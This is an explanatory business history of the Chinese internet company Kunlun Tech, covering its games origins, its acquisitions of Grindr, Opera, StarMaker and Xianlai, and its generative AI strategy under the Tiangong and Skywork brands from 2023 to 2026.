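# Kunlun Tech's history and its 2023 turn to generative AI

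## How a games company became an owner of Opera and StarMaker

Kunlun Tech (昆仑万维) is a Chinese internet company listed in Shenzhen (stock code 300418). It began in 2008 with browser games, spent the second half of the 2010s buying other internet businesses, and in 2023 declared artificial intelligence its priority. In 2025 it had 2,394 employees and revenue of 8.2 billion yuan (about US$1.15 billion), 94% of it from outside China.

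About two thirds of that revenue came from Opera, the Norwegian maker of web browsers, and StarMaker, a singing app, both of which Kunlun Tech bought. Published accounts give different dates for the purchases, mostly because some writers count from the first investment and others from the day Kunlun Tech took control. The difference matters because the group's revenue includes a business's sales only when the group controls that business.

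### The founder and the games business

Zhou Yahui founded Kunlun Tech on 27 March 2008, when he was 31. According to 昆仑万维's *2025 年年度报告* (2026), the company's annual report for 2025, he studied precision instruments at Tsinghua University and ran an internet firm called Huoshen Interactive from 2000 to 2004. Its website carried animations by students and other amateurs, and the firm closed because it made no money. Zhou went back to Tsinghua for a master's degree, but before finishing it he took a job developing new business at the group behind Renren, a Chinese social network. Fang Han, who had also worked for that group, joined Kunlun Tech in its first month and is now its chairman and general manager.

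In its early years, Kunlun Tech developed and published web games. Its *About Us* lists *Kunlun World* and *Tale of Wuxia* among the first titles and describes the company as one of the first Chinese developers to sell games abroad. The foreign business did start early, in 2009. As players moved to phones, Kunlun Tech set up a mobile games business in 2012 and from 2015 concentrated on developing mobile games in-house. On 21 January 2015 it listed on ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for younger, faster-growing companies.

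Zhou was general manager until June 2018 and chairman until April 2020, when he stepped down to concentrate on OPay, a payments company that developed inside Opera and does most of its business in Nigeria. He left the board in 2021 and returned as a director in January 2026.

Zhou controlled the company throughout. At the end of 2025 he held 11.56% of the shares in his own name, and Beijing Yingrui Century, a partnership he manages, held another 15.11%. The two act together, which gives Zhou 26.67% of the votes. His former wife, Li Qiong, owns 7.67%. She received shares then worth about US$1.1 billion in their 2016 divorce. No other shareholder has as much as 2%, so Zhou's votes are enough to control the company. Zhou and the partnership have promised not to sell any shares before July 2029.

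### Grindr and the American review

After the listing, Kunlun Tech began a period of acquisitions. In January 2016 it paid US$93 million for 60% of Grindr, an American dating app used mainly by gay men. Two years later it bought the rest for US$152 million, and Zhou became Grindr's interim chief executive. In August 2018 Kunlun Tech's board approved a plan to list Grindr on the stock market.

Grindr did not go public under Kunlun Tech. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government panel that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, told Kunlun Tech that Chinese ownership of Grindr was a national security risk. By March 2019 the company had halted the listing and was looking for a buyer. The likely concern was that users' personal data could be used for blackmail. Grindr tracks users' locations to show them who is nearby, and some users also record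 their HIV status.

In March 2020 Kunlun Tech agreed to sell its 98.59% stake in Grindr to San Vicente Acquisition, an American investor group, for US$608.5 million. Grindr's managers and core employees kept the other 1.41%. The United States approved the sale that May.

Kunlun Tech had paid US$245 million in all for Grindr, so the forced sale brought in nearly two and a half times its outlay, before tax and costs. But the company missed Grindr's later growth. Grindr listed in New York in 2022 and had revenue of US$440 million in 2025, more than two thirds of Opera's. The sale also showed that Kunlun Tech could be forced to give up a completed purchase years later, which is a standing risk for a Chinese group that earns nearly all its money abroad.

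### Opera, from a minority stake to a subsidiary

Opera dates from 1995 and is one of the oldest browser companies still in business. In February 2016 a Chinese consortium led by Kunlun Tech and the security software company Qihoo 360 offered US$1.2 billion for all of Opera's Norwegian parent at the time, Opera Software ASA, but the offer failed to win regulatory approval. In July the parent agreed instead to sell the consortium the browser, the privacy and performance apps and the Opera brand for US$600 million. CFIUS, which later objected to Kunlun's ownership of Grindr, cleared this deal on 31 October, and it closed on 4 November 2016.

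The consortium as a whole paid the US$600 million. Kunlun Tech's share was 48%, short of a majority, but Zhou became Opera's chief executive and held that post until 2025. Opera listed on Nasdaq in July 2018 and raised US$115 million.

The purchase brought Kunlun Tech a large audience outside China and non-gaming income from advertising and from search engines, which pay for the searches that Opera's users make. It also took the group into finance in Africa. That effort produced OPay, but also two Kenyan lending apps that critics accused in 2020 of charging up to 876% a year. Opera gave up majority ownership of the lending business that August and sold its remaining stake in 2022.

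Kunlun Tech's holding in Opera passed 50% only in 2021. By mid-2022 Opera was telling American investors that its parent indirectly owned 55.60% of its shares and that Opera was therefore a consolidated subsidiary. The stake is now about 69%. In its *Form 20-F* for 2025, its annual report to the American securities regulator, Opera warns investors that it is a "controlled company", meaning that a single shareholder has most of the votes. A share buyback can raise a parent's percentage if only the other shareholders sell, so Opera has arranged its 2026 buyback to buy from the public and its majority shareholder in proportion to their holdings, which keeps the public's percentage the same.

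Under consolidation accounting, a parent company reports all the revenue of any company it controls, even one it only partly owns. Under the test in 昆仑万维's annual report, a parent controls another company if it has power over that company, its returns vary with how that company does, and it can use its power to affect those returns. If it has influence but not control, it reports none of the other company's revenue and records its share of the profit or loss as a single line of investment income.

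Opera's 2025 results show how control changes what Kunlun Tech reports. Opera had revenue of US$615 million and net income of US$108 million. With a 48% stake and no control, Kunlun Tech would have reported roughly US$52 million of investment income and no revenue from Opera. With 69% and control, it reports all US$615 million as revenue. About US$33 million of Opera's profit is then allocated to outside shareholders, and about US$75 million counts towards Kunlun Tech's own profit, which the accounts call net profit attributable to shareholders. Gaining control can therefore greatly increase a group's reported revenue even if the business it controls has not grown. These figures are rounded and ignore differences between Opera's accounting standards and China's.

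This ownership chain also lets Zhou control Opera with a minority economic interest. His side has 26.67% of Kunlun Tech, which has about 69% of Opera, so the economic interest in Opera through this chain is at most 18%. He controls both companies and is Opera's executive chairman.

### StarMaker

StarMaker is a social app built around karaoke. Users record songs, sing together, talk in voice rooms, watch live broadcasts and pay for virtual goods. The company behind it is Star Group, through which Kunlun Tech bought the start-up Singularity AI in 2023.

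*昆仑万维用AI“以旧换新”*, an article contributed to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, dates the purchase of StarMaker to January 2018. Kunlun Tech's company history dates the acquisition of Star Group to 2021, when the company brought both Star Group and Opera into its accounts, but also lists Star Group among its main businesses in 2020. The most natural reading is that Kunlun Tech invested in StarMaker in 2018 and took control in 2021, just as it had invested in Opera before taking control of it. The company's filings include undertakings that fit this reading. Zhou signed them in October 2020 in connection with an "asset restructuring", promising not to compete with Kunlun Tech and to keep any dealings with it at market prices. The undertakings do not name the business, but a controlling shareholder would give such promises when the listed company was about to take over assets in which he had an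 interest.

Neither the article nor the company history states what Kunlun paid for StarMaker or what percentage it bought, so the cost cannot be compared with that of the other purchases. In 2025 the StarMaker business had revenue of 1.06 billion yuan, which was 12.9% of the group's total and 4% less than the year before.

Kunlun Tech's acquisitions also added goodwill to its balance sheet. Goodwill is an asset equal to the amount paid for a business above the fair value of its identifiable assets minus its debts. At the end of 2025 the company carried 4.83 billion yuan of goodwill, nearly a quarter of its total assets. Of that goodwill, 3.11 billion yuan related to businesses in Norway and Singapore. If the acquired businesses do worse than expected, the company has to write down the goodwill and record a loss. Its auditors treat the goodwill estimate as one of the main points to check.

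### Xianlai and the shrinking of games

One large purchase of the period was Xianlai, a Chinese games company founded in April 2016. It makes mahjong and card games that follow the local rules of particular provinces. It grew through what is known in the trade as the room-card model, in which a player buys a "room card" from the company, opens a private table online and invites friends to it (金融界, *剥离昔日“现金牛”闲徕互娱，昆仑万维为AI信仰“充值”7.5亿*, 2026). The model suited smaller cities, where people already played together, and it cost little to run.

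Xianlai made money almost immediately. The same article puts its net profit at 284 million yuan by the end of November 2016. *昆仑万维宣布出售旗下棋牌游戏公司闲徕互娱* (杨, 2026) gives 242 million for the second half of that year, on revenue of 400 million. The two figures differ slightly, but by either one, a company only months old was keeping more than half of its revenue as profit. Kunlun Tech bought 51% of Xianlai in December 2016 and the rest in stages in 2018 and 2019, for over 3.5 billion yuan in total.

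The purchase agreement included a promise that Xianlai would make 3.018 billion yuan of net profit from 2019 to 2021, counting the lower of each year's profit with and without one-off items. Its 2019 profit of 934 million yuan met that year's target, but its 2020 profit of 979 million did not, so the target must have risen faster than the profit. The three-year total was 2.869 billion yuan, 149 million (5%) less than promised. This implies a profit of about 956 million in 2021, which also missed the target. Even so, in three years Xianlai earned about four fifths of what Kunlun Tech had paid for it.

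Xianlai's business ran into trouble from 2018, when the Chinese authorities tightened their control of online card games after several platforms came under suspicion of gambling. Poker games of the Texas hold'em type disappeared from the market. Room cards were a particular concern because friends who met at a private table could settle their bets in cash afterwards, without the platform's knowledge. Xianlai's growth stopped and its income then fell, with revenue down to 316 million yuan by 2025. Its profit that year was 172 million yuan according to 昆仑万维's annual report but 72 million according to both 金融界 and 杨. None of them explains the difference, but either figure is a fraction of the earlier level. In August 2026 Kunlun Tech announced that it would sell the company.

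Games as a whole declined too. They brought in about a third of Kunlun Tech's revenue in 2021, according to a commentator on 钛媒体, though that figure is best treated as approximate. The company's audited numbers put the share at 7.85% in 2024 and 4.33% in 2025. The latest drop is partly due to the group's total revenue growing by 45% in 2025, but games revenue also fell by a fifth, from 444 million yuan to 355 million. With total revenue unchanged, that fall would have reduced the share to about 6.3%.

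Xianlai made up most of what remained of the games business, which had originally been Kunlun Tech's only business. If all of Xianlai's 316 million yuan in revenue counts as games revenue, Kunlun Tech's other games, including those it developed itself, brought in only about 40 million yuan in 2025, or half of one percent of the company's revenue.

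## The 2023 decision to put AI first

As its games business shrank, Kunlun Tech made AI its priority. In 2023 it adopted the slogan "All in AGI and AIGC". AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. AIGC, AI-generated content, is the usual Chinese business term for generative AI. That year the company also opened a chatbot called Tiangong (天工) to testers, bought the start-up that had co-developed it, and took control of a chip company. Critics in the Chinese press doubted that AI could rescue a slowing business. Kunlun Tech responds that it had been working on AI since 2020.

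### AI work before ChatGPT

Accounts of what Kunlun Tech began in 2020 vary. The company's summary of its 2023 annual report, *2023 年年度报告摘要* (昆仑万维, 2024), says only that it started to follow large models and AI-generated content in 2020. On its website, Kunlun Tech (2023) says it moved into AI music that year. Cinda Securities, a Chinese broker, went further in April 2024, saying that Kunlun Tech set up a team in 2020 to develop a large model of the same type as GPT-3, an early language model from the American company OpenAI.

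The bigger claim may partly rest on the work of Singularity AI (奇点智源), a start-up that Kunlun Tech later bought. Singularity AI began work on a Chinese GPT-3 in October 2020 and finished training it in March 2021, according to *Kunlun Tech's Subsidiary to Acquire the Entire Equity of Singularity AI* (Notrice, 2023). The model had 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By Kunlun Tech's own account, the two companies became partners only in 2022, so anyone who credits Kunlun Tech with language models from 2020 may be counting Singularity AI's work.

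Kunlun Tech's work on AI music is better documented. The company opened a laboratory for AI composition, MusicX Lab, in January 2022, and that July announced five songs composed by software. Its press release, *StarX MusicX Lab Enters the era of Digital Content Creation* (2022), reports that the songs were on more than 180 music platforms and mentions recordings by singers in Indonesia and Malaysia. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of that November, so the excitement that followed did not prompt this work.

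On 15 December 2022 Kunlun Tech released four models under the Tiangong name. *多领域布局 AIGC，主业稳健* (2023), a broker's note from 华泰研究, lists them as SkyPaint for images, SkyMusic for music, SkyText for text and SkyCode for programming. ChatGPT had launched only two weeks before, which was too little time to build four models, so this work too must have started earlier. But Kunlun Tech's announced partnership with the start-up Singularity AI covered language, images and programming, leaving out only music.

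### The launches of 2023

By 9 February 2023, Kunlun Tech had told investors that its Opera browser would add OpenAI's ChatGPT. This was Kunlun Tech's first AI news of the year. TechNode reported that Opera would connect through OpenAI's API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model, and that a "shorten" button in the address bar would summarise web pages. Kunlun Tech presented the arrangement as a partnership, though OpenAI sells API access to developers generally. Opera then released its own assistant, Aria, which had passed a million users by the end of June.

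On 25 February Kunlun Tech promised a Chinese product like ChatGPT before the end of the year. It would develop the product with Singularity AI. According to *China’s Kunlun Tech Invests USD44 Million to Develop ChatGPT-Like Product* (Liao, 2023), Singularity AI would own the intellectual property and Kunlun Tech would receive half of any net profit. Testing by invitation began on 17 April.

At launch the company called the model Tiangong 3.5 and described it as China's first "200-billion-level" rival to ChatGPT. It reached that figure by adding the parameter counts of two models, each with about 100 billion, one to generate text and one to rank the results. The version number matched GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. In its annual report summary, the company called the same release Tiangong 1.0 and described it as self-developed, although Singularity AI had owned the intellectual property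 when testing began.

On 23 August 2023 Kunlun Tech released Tiangong AI Search, which answers a question with a summary and links to its sources. The company calls it the first AI search product in China. In September Kunlun Tech hired Yan Shuicheng, a well-known AI researcher and former chief scientist of the Singapore internet group Sea. He became head of a new research institute and co-chief executive of the Tiangong business. Cinda Securities lists the other co-chief executive as Zhou Yahui, who was not on Kunlun Tech's board at the time.

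On 30 October the company released Skywork-13B, a family of smaller language models, together with 600 gigabytes of Chinese training text. Anyone could download the models and use them commercially without asking permission. Tiangong opened to the general public only after 3 November, when it completed the registration that China requires of generative AI services.

Accounts differ on whether the "All in" slogan dates from late 2022 or from 2023, but the later date has better support. Kunlun Tech did not use the phrase in a June 2023 website post listing its AI achievements, which would have been an obvious place for it. By 20 July, DoNews, a Chinese technology site, had put "All in AGI" in quotation marks in a headline. In August, the company's half-year report, 昆仑万维's *2023 年半年度报告* (2023), described "All in" AGI and AIGC as its long-term strategy, without attributing the words to anyone.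 Someone may well have said them earlier, but they probably became the official line in mid-2023. The board still used the slogan in a resolution of April 2026.

### What the company told investors

In February 2023, Kunlun Tech wrote on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's investor Q&A website that its AI music model had launched in mid-2022. It said the model had partners in the music, education, car and games industries and had produced some income.

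After the company promised its ChatGPT-like product, the stock exchange asked for details. Kunlun Tech replied on 16 March that its AI businesses had not yet produced any revenue and were unlikely to have much effect on that year's finances. In early April it repeated this to shareholders and added that further spending on AI could hurt its 2023 results, according to the financial newspaper 中国证券报 (2023). Several other companies whose shares had risen on hopes for AI issued similar warnings that week.

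The exchange then sent Kunlun Tech a regulatory letter. According to Li, in a summary of *Yicai Global*'s reporting, the exchange found that the company had broken its disclosure rules in its answers to investors. Kunlun Tech had not given an objective and complete account of the state of its AI business, the effect on its results and the risks, at a time when products like ChatGPT were attracting great attention. Li dates the admission about revenue to a reply of 13 April, but Liao had reported the same admission in March. The company had therefore corrected itself about a month before the letter became public, and the breach was in the February answer.

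In its later annual report summary, Kunlun Tech still listed AI music customers in much the same industries but gave no figures for income from them.

The letter had little effect on the share price, though its effect is hard to separate from that of Tiangong's test, which opened the same day, 17 April. The shares closed that day at 48.75 yuan (US$7.12), down 2.7% on the day but up 238% since the start of the year. A general warning had hurt them more a week earlier. They fell 17.3% in a day when a newspaper affiliated with China's cabinet wrote of an AI bubble, according to Yicai Global's *China AI Stocks Tumble in Shanghai, Shenzhen on Bubble Warning*. *Kunlun Tech’s Stock Surges After Chinese Internet Firm Invites Users to Test* (Tang, 2023) reported that the shares regained 9.5% the next day, after the company invited users to test Tiangong. By the end of April they stood at 65.16 yuan,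 a third higher than after the letter, according to *2023 年一季报点评* (张, 周 and 陈, 2023).

### The purchase of Singularity AI

Until June 2023, Kunlun Tech was promoting a model it did not own. On 14 June, it announced that it would buy Singularity AI outright in a two-step deal.

First, Star Group, the subsidiary behind StarMaker, would issue new shares to Singularity AI's owners in exchange for the whole start-up, at an agreed value of US$160 million. Then Kunlun Group, a wholly owned subsidiary of Kunlun Tech, would buy US$400 million of new shares in Star Group. The headline of Tang (2023), *Kunlun Tech to Spend USD560 Million to Acquire, Increase Capital of LLM*, adds the two sums together, but the sellers received shares, and the US$400 million was to move within the group.

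The share counts appear in 立信会计师事务所's *关于 Skywork AI Inc.2023 年度业绩承诺完成情况的说明专项审核报告* (2024), an auditor's report on whether Star Group had met its profit targets:

| Owner of Star Group | Shares before (millions) | Stake before | Shares after (millions) | Stake after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunlun Tech, through two subsidiaries | 496.0 | 80.00% | 1,012.7 | 75.38% |
| Happy Entertainment Limited | 124.0 | 20.00% | 124.0 | 9.23% |
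| Singularity AI Holdings Limited (the seller) | 0 | 0% | 206.7 | 15.38% |
| Total | 620.0 | 100% | 1,343.3 | 100% |

The seller received 206.7 million shares for a business priced at US$160 million, or about 77 cents a share. Kunlun Group's 516.7 million new shares, for US$400 million, were priced the same. At that price, the 620 million existing shares were worth US$480 million, the value given in 中天华资产评估's *Star Group Interactive Inc.股东全部权益价值评估报告* (2023). After both steps, Star Group would be worth US$1.04 billion: the original US$480 million, the start-up's US$160 million and the US$400 million of new money.

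The same counts explain why some reports give the sellers 25% of Star Group and others 15.4%. The sellers had 25% after the first step, when Kunlun Tech's side had fallen from 80% to 60%. The second step raised Kunlun Tech back to 75% and reduced the sellers to 15.4%.

At the end of 2023, Kunlun Group had not yet paid the US$400 million it had promised for its new shares in Star Group, although Star Group had already issued them and the other owners' percentages had fallen.

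The price was high for a business of Singularity AI's size. The start-up had revenue of 4.2 million yuan in 2022 and lost 10.9 million, then lost another 23.7 million in the first quarter of 2023. Kunlun Tech was paying about 270 times annual revenue, while the appraisers valued Star Group, which was profitable, at about three times revenue. It got the team and full control of Tiangong's intellectual property, and little else. Group goodwill rose by 1.18 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year, according to 昆仑万维's *2023 年第三季度报告* (2023), mainly because of this purchase. The price of US$160 million was worth about 1.16 billion yuan, so even after allowing for currency movements, most of it became goodwill.

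The day after the announcement, the exchange asked Kunlun Tech whether building a "world-leading AGI platform" was feasible, whether the price was fair and whether the deal harmed small shareholders. Investors seemed less worried. The shares rose more than 13% during trading on 16 June, according to 格隆匯's *A股異動丨崑崙萬維大升超13%,擬收購SingularityAI全部股權*.

Small shareholders would have had most to fear if an insider had been among the sellers. None of the documents on the deal shows one, but they do not rule it out, because the registered seller is a holding company and the auditors do not name its owners. Kunlun Tech's half-year report said the company had not bought or sold assets or shares in deals with related parties, meaning people or firms connected to it. That statement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same chapter lists, under "other" related-party dealings, the sale of a small-loan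 subsidiary for 515 million yuan to a buyer owned by a firm in which Zhou held 66.7%. Still, the company did disclose that sale, and it made no such disclosure about Singularity AI.

On 30 June, shareholders approved an investment by a controlled subsidiary, evidently this one. Turnout was 4.61%, compared with about 13% at each of the year's three earlier meetings. Zhou, his partnership and his former wife, Li Qiong, each held more than 10% of the shares, so none of them can have voted all their shares. They may have had to abstain, as Chinese rules require of shareholders with an interest in a deal, or they may have chosen not to vote. The partnership held nearly 16%, so it cannot have voted all its shares at the earlier meetings either.

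On 20 June Kunlun Tech announced that Li would sell up to 3% of the company, and the next day the shares fell 20% to 50.34 yuan, according to *China's Kunlun Tech Tanks as Billionaire Divorcee Plots Selling up to 3%* (Liao, 2023). She promised to lend the company more than half of the after-tax proceeds for its AI work. When the exchange asked about the timing, Kunlun Tech replied that Li had not known of the Singularity AI deal in advance. 格隆匯's *崑崙萬維(300418.SZ):股東借款安排讓公司資金儲備更加豐富* also quotes the company's estimate that competing in large models would take reserves of at least US$1 billion over the long term. At the end of March it had cash and tradable investments of 2.56 billion yuan, a little over a third of that estimate.

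### A stake in a chip company

In September 2023 Kunlun Tech extended its AI plans to hardware. It announced that two subsidiaries would invest 680 million yuan in Aijie Kexin, a Beijing start-up that designs AI chips, for a 58% stake. The subsidiaries received newly issued shares, so the money funded the start-up's development instead of going to existing owners. The terms valued Aijie Kexin at about 1.17 billion yuan including the new money, or about 490 million without it.

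*China's Kunlun Tech to Buy 58% Stake in AI Startup Aijie Kexin* (Xu, 2023) reported that the stated purpose of the deal was to secure a stable supply of computing power. Aijie Kexin was working on chips for generating content and running AI games, and its founder, Jiang Yimin, was to collaborate with the Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chinese companies had good reason to worry about supply because the United States had restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

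But Kunlun Tech had no immediate shortage of computing power. In its half-year report, published less than a month earlier, it said its existing machines could train its text models and its planned models for other media, and that it expected to have enough computing power for everything except video. A start-up still developing its chips also could not have filled a gap quickly. The investment makes more sense as a bet on later supply, or on the chip business itself. It also let the company say it covered the whole industry, from chips through models to applications.

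### Market fashion and earlier work

DoNews ran a series of sceptical articles about Kunlun Tech that summer. It claimed in one headline that "All in AGI" could not hide the company's loss of speed, and asked in another whether Tiangong could save it. Net profit had fallen by 44% in the first half of 2023, to 358 million yuan, mostly because gains from revaluing investments shrank by 267 million yuan. Revenue grew by 8% over the same period.

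Kunlun Tech's own statements and purchases better support the charge that it follows market fashions. In July 2022 it announced its AI songs as a contribution to "Web3.0" and the metaverse, two earlier fashions in the technology industry, and said it had "completed its Metaverse portfolio" the year before. Appraisers of Star Group found that it had paid 40,000 yuan for the web address skywork.cn, which uses the English name of Kunlun Tech's own models, and 5.68 million yuan for chatgpt.cn. By the end of March 2023 Star Group had written off only one sixtieth of the cost of each, so it had probably bought both within the previous few months.

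This sort of positioning raised share prices. On 9 February 2023 the broker Huatai Research (华泰研究) raised its target price for Kunlun Tech by 57%, from 15.89 to 24.88 yuan, without changing its profit forecasts.

Kunlun Tech's songs of July 2022 and models of that December show that its work on AI did not begin as a response to ChatGPT. Its claim to have been early in language models is weaker, because it rests largely on a partner the company did not yet own. AI was one of several interests in 2022 and became the priority only after ChatGPT had shown how much investors cared about it.

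Kunlun Tech did put resources behind the slogan. By August 2023 it counted nearly 1,000 people in its AI teams and said it had spent more than US$100 million on hardware. The hardware figure is hard to match to the balance sheet, where fixed assets of all kinds came to only 268 million yuan (about US$37 million) at the end of June. Much of the equipment must have been on order or recorded elsewhere. The investment in Aijie Kexin is stronger evidence of commitment, partly because the company was still adding to its AI spending after its shares had lost their earlier gains. On the morning after the announcement, the shares traded at 30.56 yuan, almost exactly their price in March, before Tiangong's launch.

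## How the AI business is organised under the Tiangong and Skywork names

Kunlun Tech holds its AI business through Skywork AI Inc., a subsidiary in which other shareholders own about a quarter. Tiangong is the Chinese brand and Skywork the English one. In the company's results, "Tiangong AI" is a line of business, not a legal entity, so its revenue is not the revenue of Skywork AI Inc.

### From the listed parent to the operating units

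Skywork AI Inc. appears to be Star Group, the company behind the StarMaker singing app, under a new name. When auditors checked in 2024 whether Star Group had met its profit targets, they called the company Skywork AI Inc. It therefore includes Singularity AI, the start-up that Star Group bought with its own shares in 2023. After the purchase, Kunlun Tech held 75.38% of Star Group, and Singularity AI's sellers and Happy Entertainment Limited held the rest.

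In an October 2025 filing about bank credit, Kunlun Tech reported that it owned 74.34% of Skywork AI Pte. Ltd. through two subsidiaries, Kunlun Group Limited and Hong Kong Kunlun Tech Holding Limited. It did not name the other owners or explain how this company relates to Skywork AI Inc. The percentage is so close to the earlier figure that the two companies probably have the same ultimate owners, with one holding the other.

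Skywork AI Pte. Ltd. wholly owns two Beijing companies. Kunlun Tiangong, founded in 2020, had revenue of 522 million yuan (about US$73 million) in 2024 and lost 169 million. Tiangong Zhili, founded a week after Kunlun Tech announced the Singularity AI purchase, had revenue of only 17 million yuan and lost 586 million. Tiangong Zhili probably does much of the costly development work, although the two companies have almost the same registered business.

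By mid-2025 both companies' debts exceeded their assets, by 791 million yuan in Tiangong Zhili's case. Neither had any bank loans, so other group companies were probably funding them. When they applied for a shared credit line of 50 million yuan, Kunlun Tech guaranteed it and the other shareholders did not. According to FilingReader's *Beijing Kunlun Tech details 2026 subsidiary guarantee limits* (2025), a machine-written summary of a filing, the board then approved guarantees of up to 300 million yuan for 2026, apparently for the same two companies. Kunlun Tech bears all the risk on these guarantees, although it owns only three quarters of the business.

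### The 2025 capital increase

In June 2025 a Kunlun investment fund agreed to make an interest-free loan of 200 million yuan to Beijing Tiangong Zhiying, another company under Skywork AI Inc. The fund wanted shares in Skywork AI Inc. Kunlun Tech's board said in a resolution that month that a convertible loan, which the lender can exchange for shares, would deliver the money sooner.

Skywork AI Inc. issued the shares that August as part of a 500 million yuan capital increase. The fund converted its loan, a subsidiary of Kunlun Tech put in another 200 million yuan, and Beijing Meelive, a subsidiary of the Hong Kong-listed live-streaming group Inkeverse, paid 100 million.

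The fund's investment was a related-party deal because the fund is an associate of Kunlun Tech, which means Kunlun Tech influences but does not control it. The independent directors reviewed the loan before the board approved it, and the rules did not require a shareholder vote. Inkeverse similarly had to disclose its part because, according to TipRanks' *Inkeverse Group Engages in Strategic Share Purchase with Skywork AI*, Kunlun Group Limited is a substantial shareholder of Inkeverse, which in Hong Kong means it holds at least 10% of the votes. Kunlun Group Limited is one of the two subsidiaries through which Kunlun Tech holds its AI business.

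Meelive received 9,950,617 preferred shares, or about 0.67% of the company, at roughly 10 yuan each. FilingReader's *Inkeverse subsidiary invests RMB100m in AI company* (2025) puts the value of Skywork AI at 15.01 billion yuan (about US$2.1 billion) as of 31 March 2025. That is twice the US$1.04 billion implied by the 2023 deal, but it is weak evidence of what an outsider would pay, because all three investors had ties to Kunlun Tech and together bought only about 3% of the company. The valuation also covers StarMaker, unless Kunlun Tech has since moved the app elsewhere in the group.

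### Who runs the business

Fang Han, who runs the parent, is also the legal representative of both Beijing companies. Kunlun Tech kept him as chairman and general manager when it renewed its board in July 2026, according to *昆仑万维CEO方汉押注AI业绩怎样？* (赵, 2026). Zhou Yahui left the board at the same time, six months after returning to it.

Zhou has run Tiangong AI since late 2025. In March 2026 he presented the group's AI strategy at a Beijing technology forum as chairman and chief executive of Tiangong AI (李, 2026, *2026中关村论坛:昆仑万维发布三大世界级AI模型 构建“3+1”AGI生态架构*). If he still has that job, he runs the AI business under a board he does not sit on, though as controlling shareholder he can largely choose its members.

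Cheng Yu, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, is Kunlun Tech's chief scientist and introduced the new models at the forum. Yan Shuicheng, whom the company hired in 2023 as co-chief executive of the Tiangong business, has probably given up that post, because 李 does not mention him and Zhou's title is now chief executive rather than co-chief executive. It is unclear whether Yan has left the company.

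In February 2026 management made AI coding skills part of performance reviews. According to DoNews, an internal letter required all staff to use an American coding tool, either OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Those who fell short faced "last-place elimination", a Chinese management practice of removing the lowest-ranked employees, in this case 5% to 20%. That would be about 120 to 480 people if applied to the whole workforce at the end of 2025. The number Kunlun Tech actually dismissed is not known.

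### The "3+1" plan and the "4+3" plan

In March 2026 Zhou called the group's strategy "3+1", meaning three platforms and one "super agent", an assistant that carries out tasks for the user, all built on four families of models. By late July, in a reply to an investor, Kunlun Tech was calling it "4+3", for the four model families and the three platforms. The new name left out the super agent, although work on it continued. In August the company wrote in *昆仑万维2026上半年营收同比增长43.55%至53.59亿，全栈AI战略进入商业兑现期* (2026) that it had launched the "4+3" strategy in March. The business news site 第一财经 published that article and tagged it as advertising.

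The plan is for the models to make content cheaply, for the group's own apps to sell it, and for the income and user data to improve the models. The four families are at different stages:

| Model family | Main releases in 2026 | Where Kunlun Tech uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Video | SkyReels-V4 (February) | Short dramas, through the SkyProduction studio software |
| Music and audio | Mureka V8 (January), V9 (March), V9.5 and O3 (July) | The Mureka song-making service |
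| Game worlds | Matrix-Game 3.0 (March), 3.5 (July), 4.0 (by November) | Research for games and robots |
| Text and multimodal | SkyClaw-v1.0 (May) | Software agents |

Short drama is the most complete of the three platforms. SkyProduction takes a script, plans the characters, scenes and camera positions, and generates the video. The videos go to DramaWave, which charges viewers, and FreeReels, which is free. By September 2026 AI had generated more than 95% of DramaWave's new series, and a series could cost less than US$20,000 to make, according to 北京商报's *昆仑万维，海外AI短剧“一哥”也烦恼* (2026).

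In music, Mureka is both the model and the product. Users can turn an idea into lyrics, a sung recording and a video with a lip-synced virtual singer. The games platform is much less developed. Its main title, *猫森小镇*, was still in closed testing in August.

Matrix-Game is a world model, which generates a scene that changes as the user moves through it. Version 3.5 has 5 billion parameters, runs at 20 frames a second on a single graphics card and keeps track of what it has shown for about a minute. Fang expects world models to become basic equipment for the games industry within three to five years. The contributed article on 钛媒体 doubts this, because large game studios have their own engineers and the model is not yet stable enough for industrial production. It also says version 3.5 performs well below Google's Genie 3 but is much easier to run.

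Outside the three platforms, the group sells the Skywork office assistant, which works with Slack, Feishu and DingTalk. It also sells Linky, an app for chatting with fictional characters.

Kunlun Tech releases some of these models openly, so that others can download and run them. Matrix-Game is the clearest current example. 李 describes version 3.0 as open source, 钛媒体 reports that the core architecture of 3.5 is open, and 中财网's *昆仑万维AI短剧放量驱动收入高增* (2026) reports the same of 4.0. The company had earlier released the language model Skywork-13B in 2023 and, according to its annual report for 2024 (昆仑万维, 2025), Skywork R1V, which reasons about images as well as text. Kunlun Tech's August account does not describe SkyReels-V4, the 2026 Mureka models or SkyClaw as open, though people can use SkyReels-V4 and Mureka V9 through the company's services. The group seems to share the models that earn little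 and keep private the ones that support its drama and music businesses.

### The chip and robot companies

Kunlun Tech no longer controls Aijie Kexin, the chip designer in which it took a 58% stake in 2023. In April 2026 Aijie Kexin agreed to raise 550 million yuan, with 450 million from outside investors, including China's national AI industry fund, and 100 million from its own managers. Kunlun Tech chose not to buy any of the new shares, and its stake was to fall to 48.65%.

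As a result, Kunlun Tech will no longer consolidate the chip company. It said in the board resolution approving the deal that it would keep an important influence over the business and that Aijie Kexin was preparing to go public.

The new shares explain only part of the loss of the majority. They make up 13.57% of the enlarged company, which would reduce a 58% holding to 50.1%. Something else must have reduced it by another 1.5 percentage points, such as an earlier issue of shares to staff, but the resolution does not give the cause. The deal valued Aijie Kexin at 4.05 billion yuan, so Kunlun Tech's remaining stake is worth about 1.97 billion on paper, nearly three times the 680 million it agreed to invest.

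The robot company, Riemann Dynamics (黎曼动力), was still a subsidiary in August 2026. It develops robots and the models that control them, and in July it released Riemann-1.0, trained partly on first-person video. It has also agreed to work with a motion-capture company to collect a million hours of robot training data. Kunlun Tech says Riemann Dynamics and Aijie Kexin will both develop independently, but so far only Aijie Kexin has major outside investors and listing plans. Riemann Dynamics is also still tied to the rest of the AI business through a partnership that involves testing Matrix-Game 3.5 alongside its own model.

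### Is Kunlun Tech a middleman?

The article on 钛媒体 argues that Kunlun Tech is an AI middleman that pays companies such as OpenAI to use their models, pays for advertising on Meta and Google to attract users, and keeps the revenue left after those costs.

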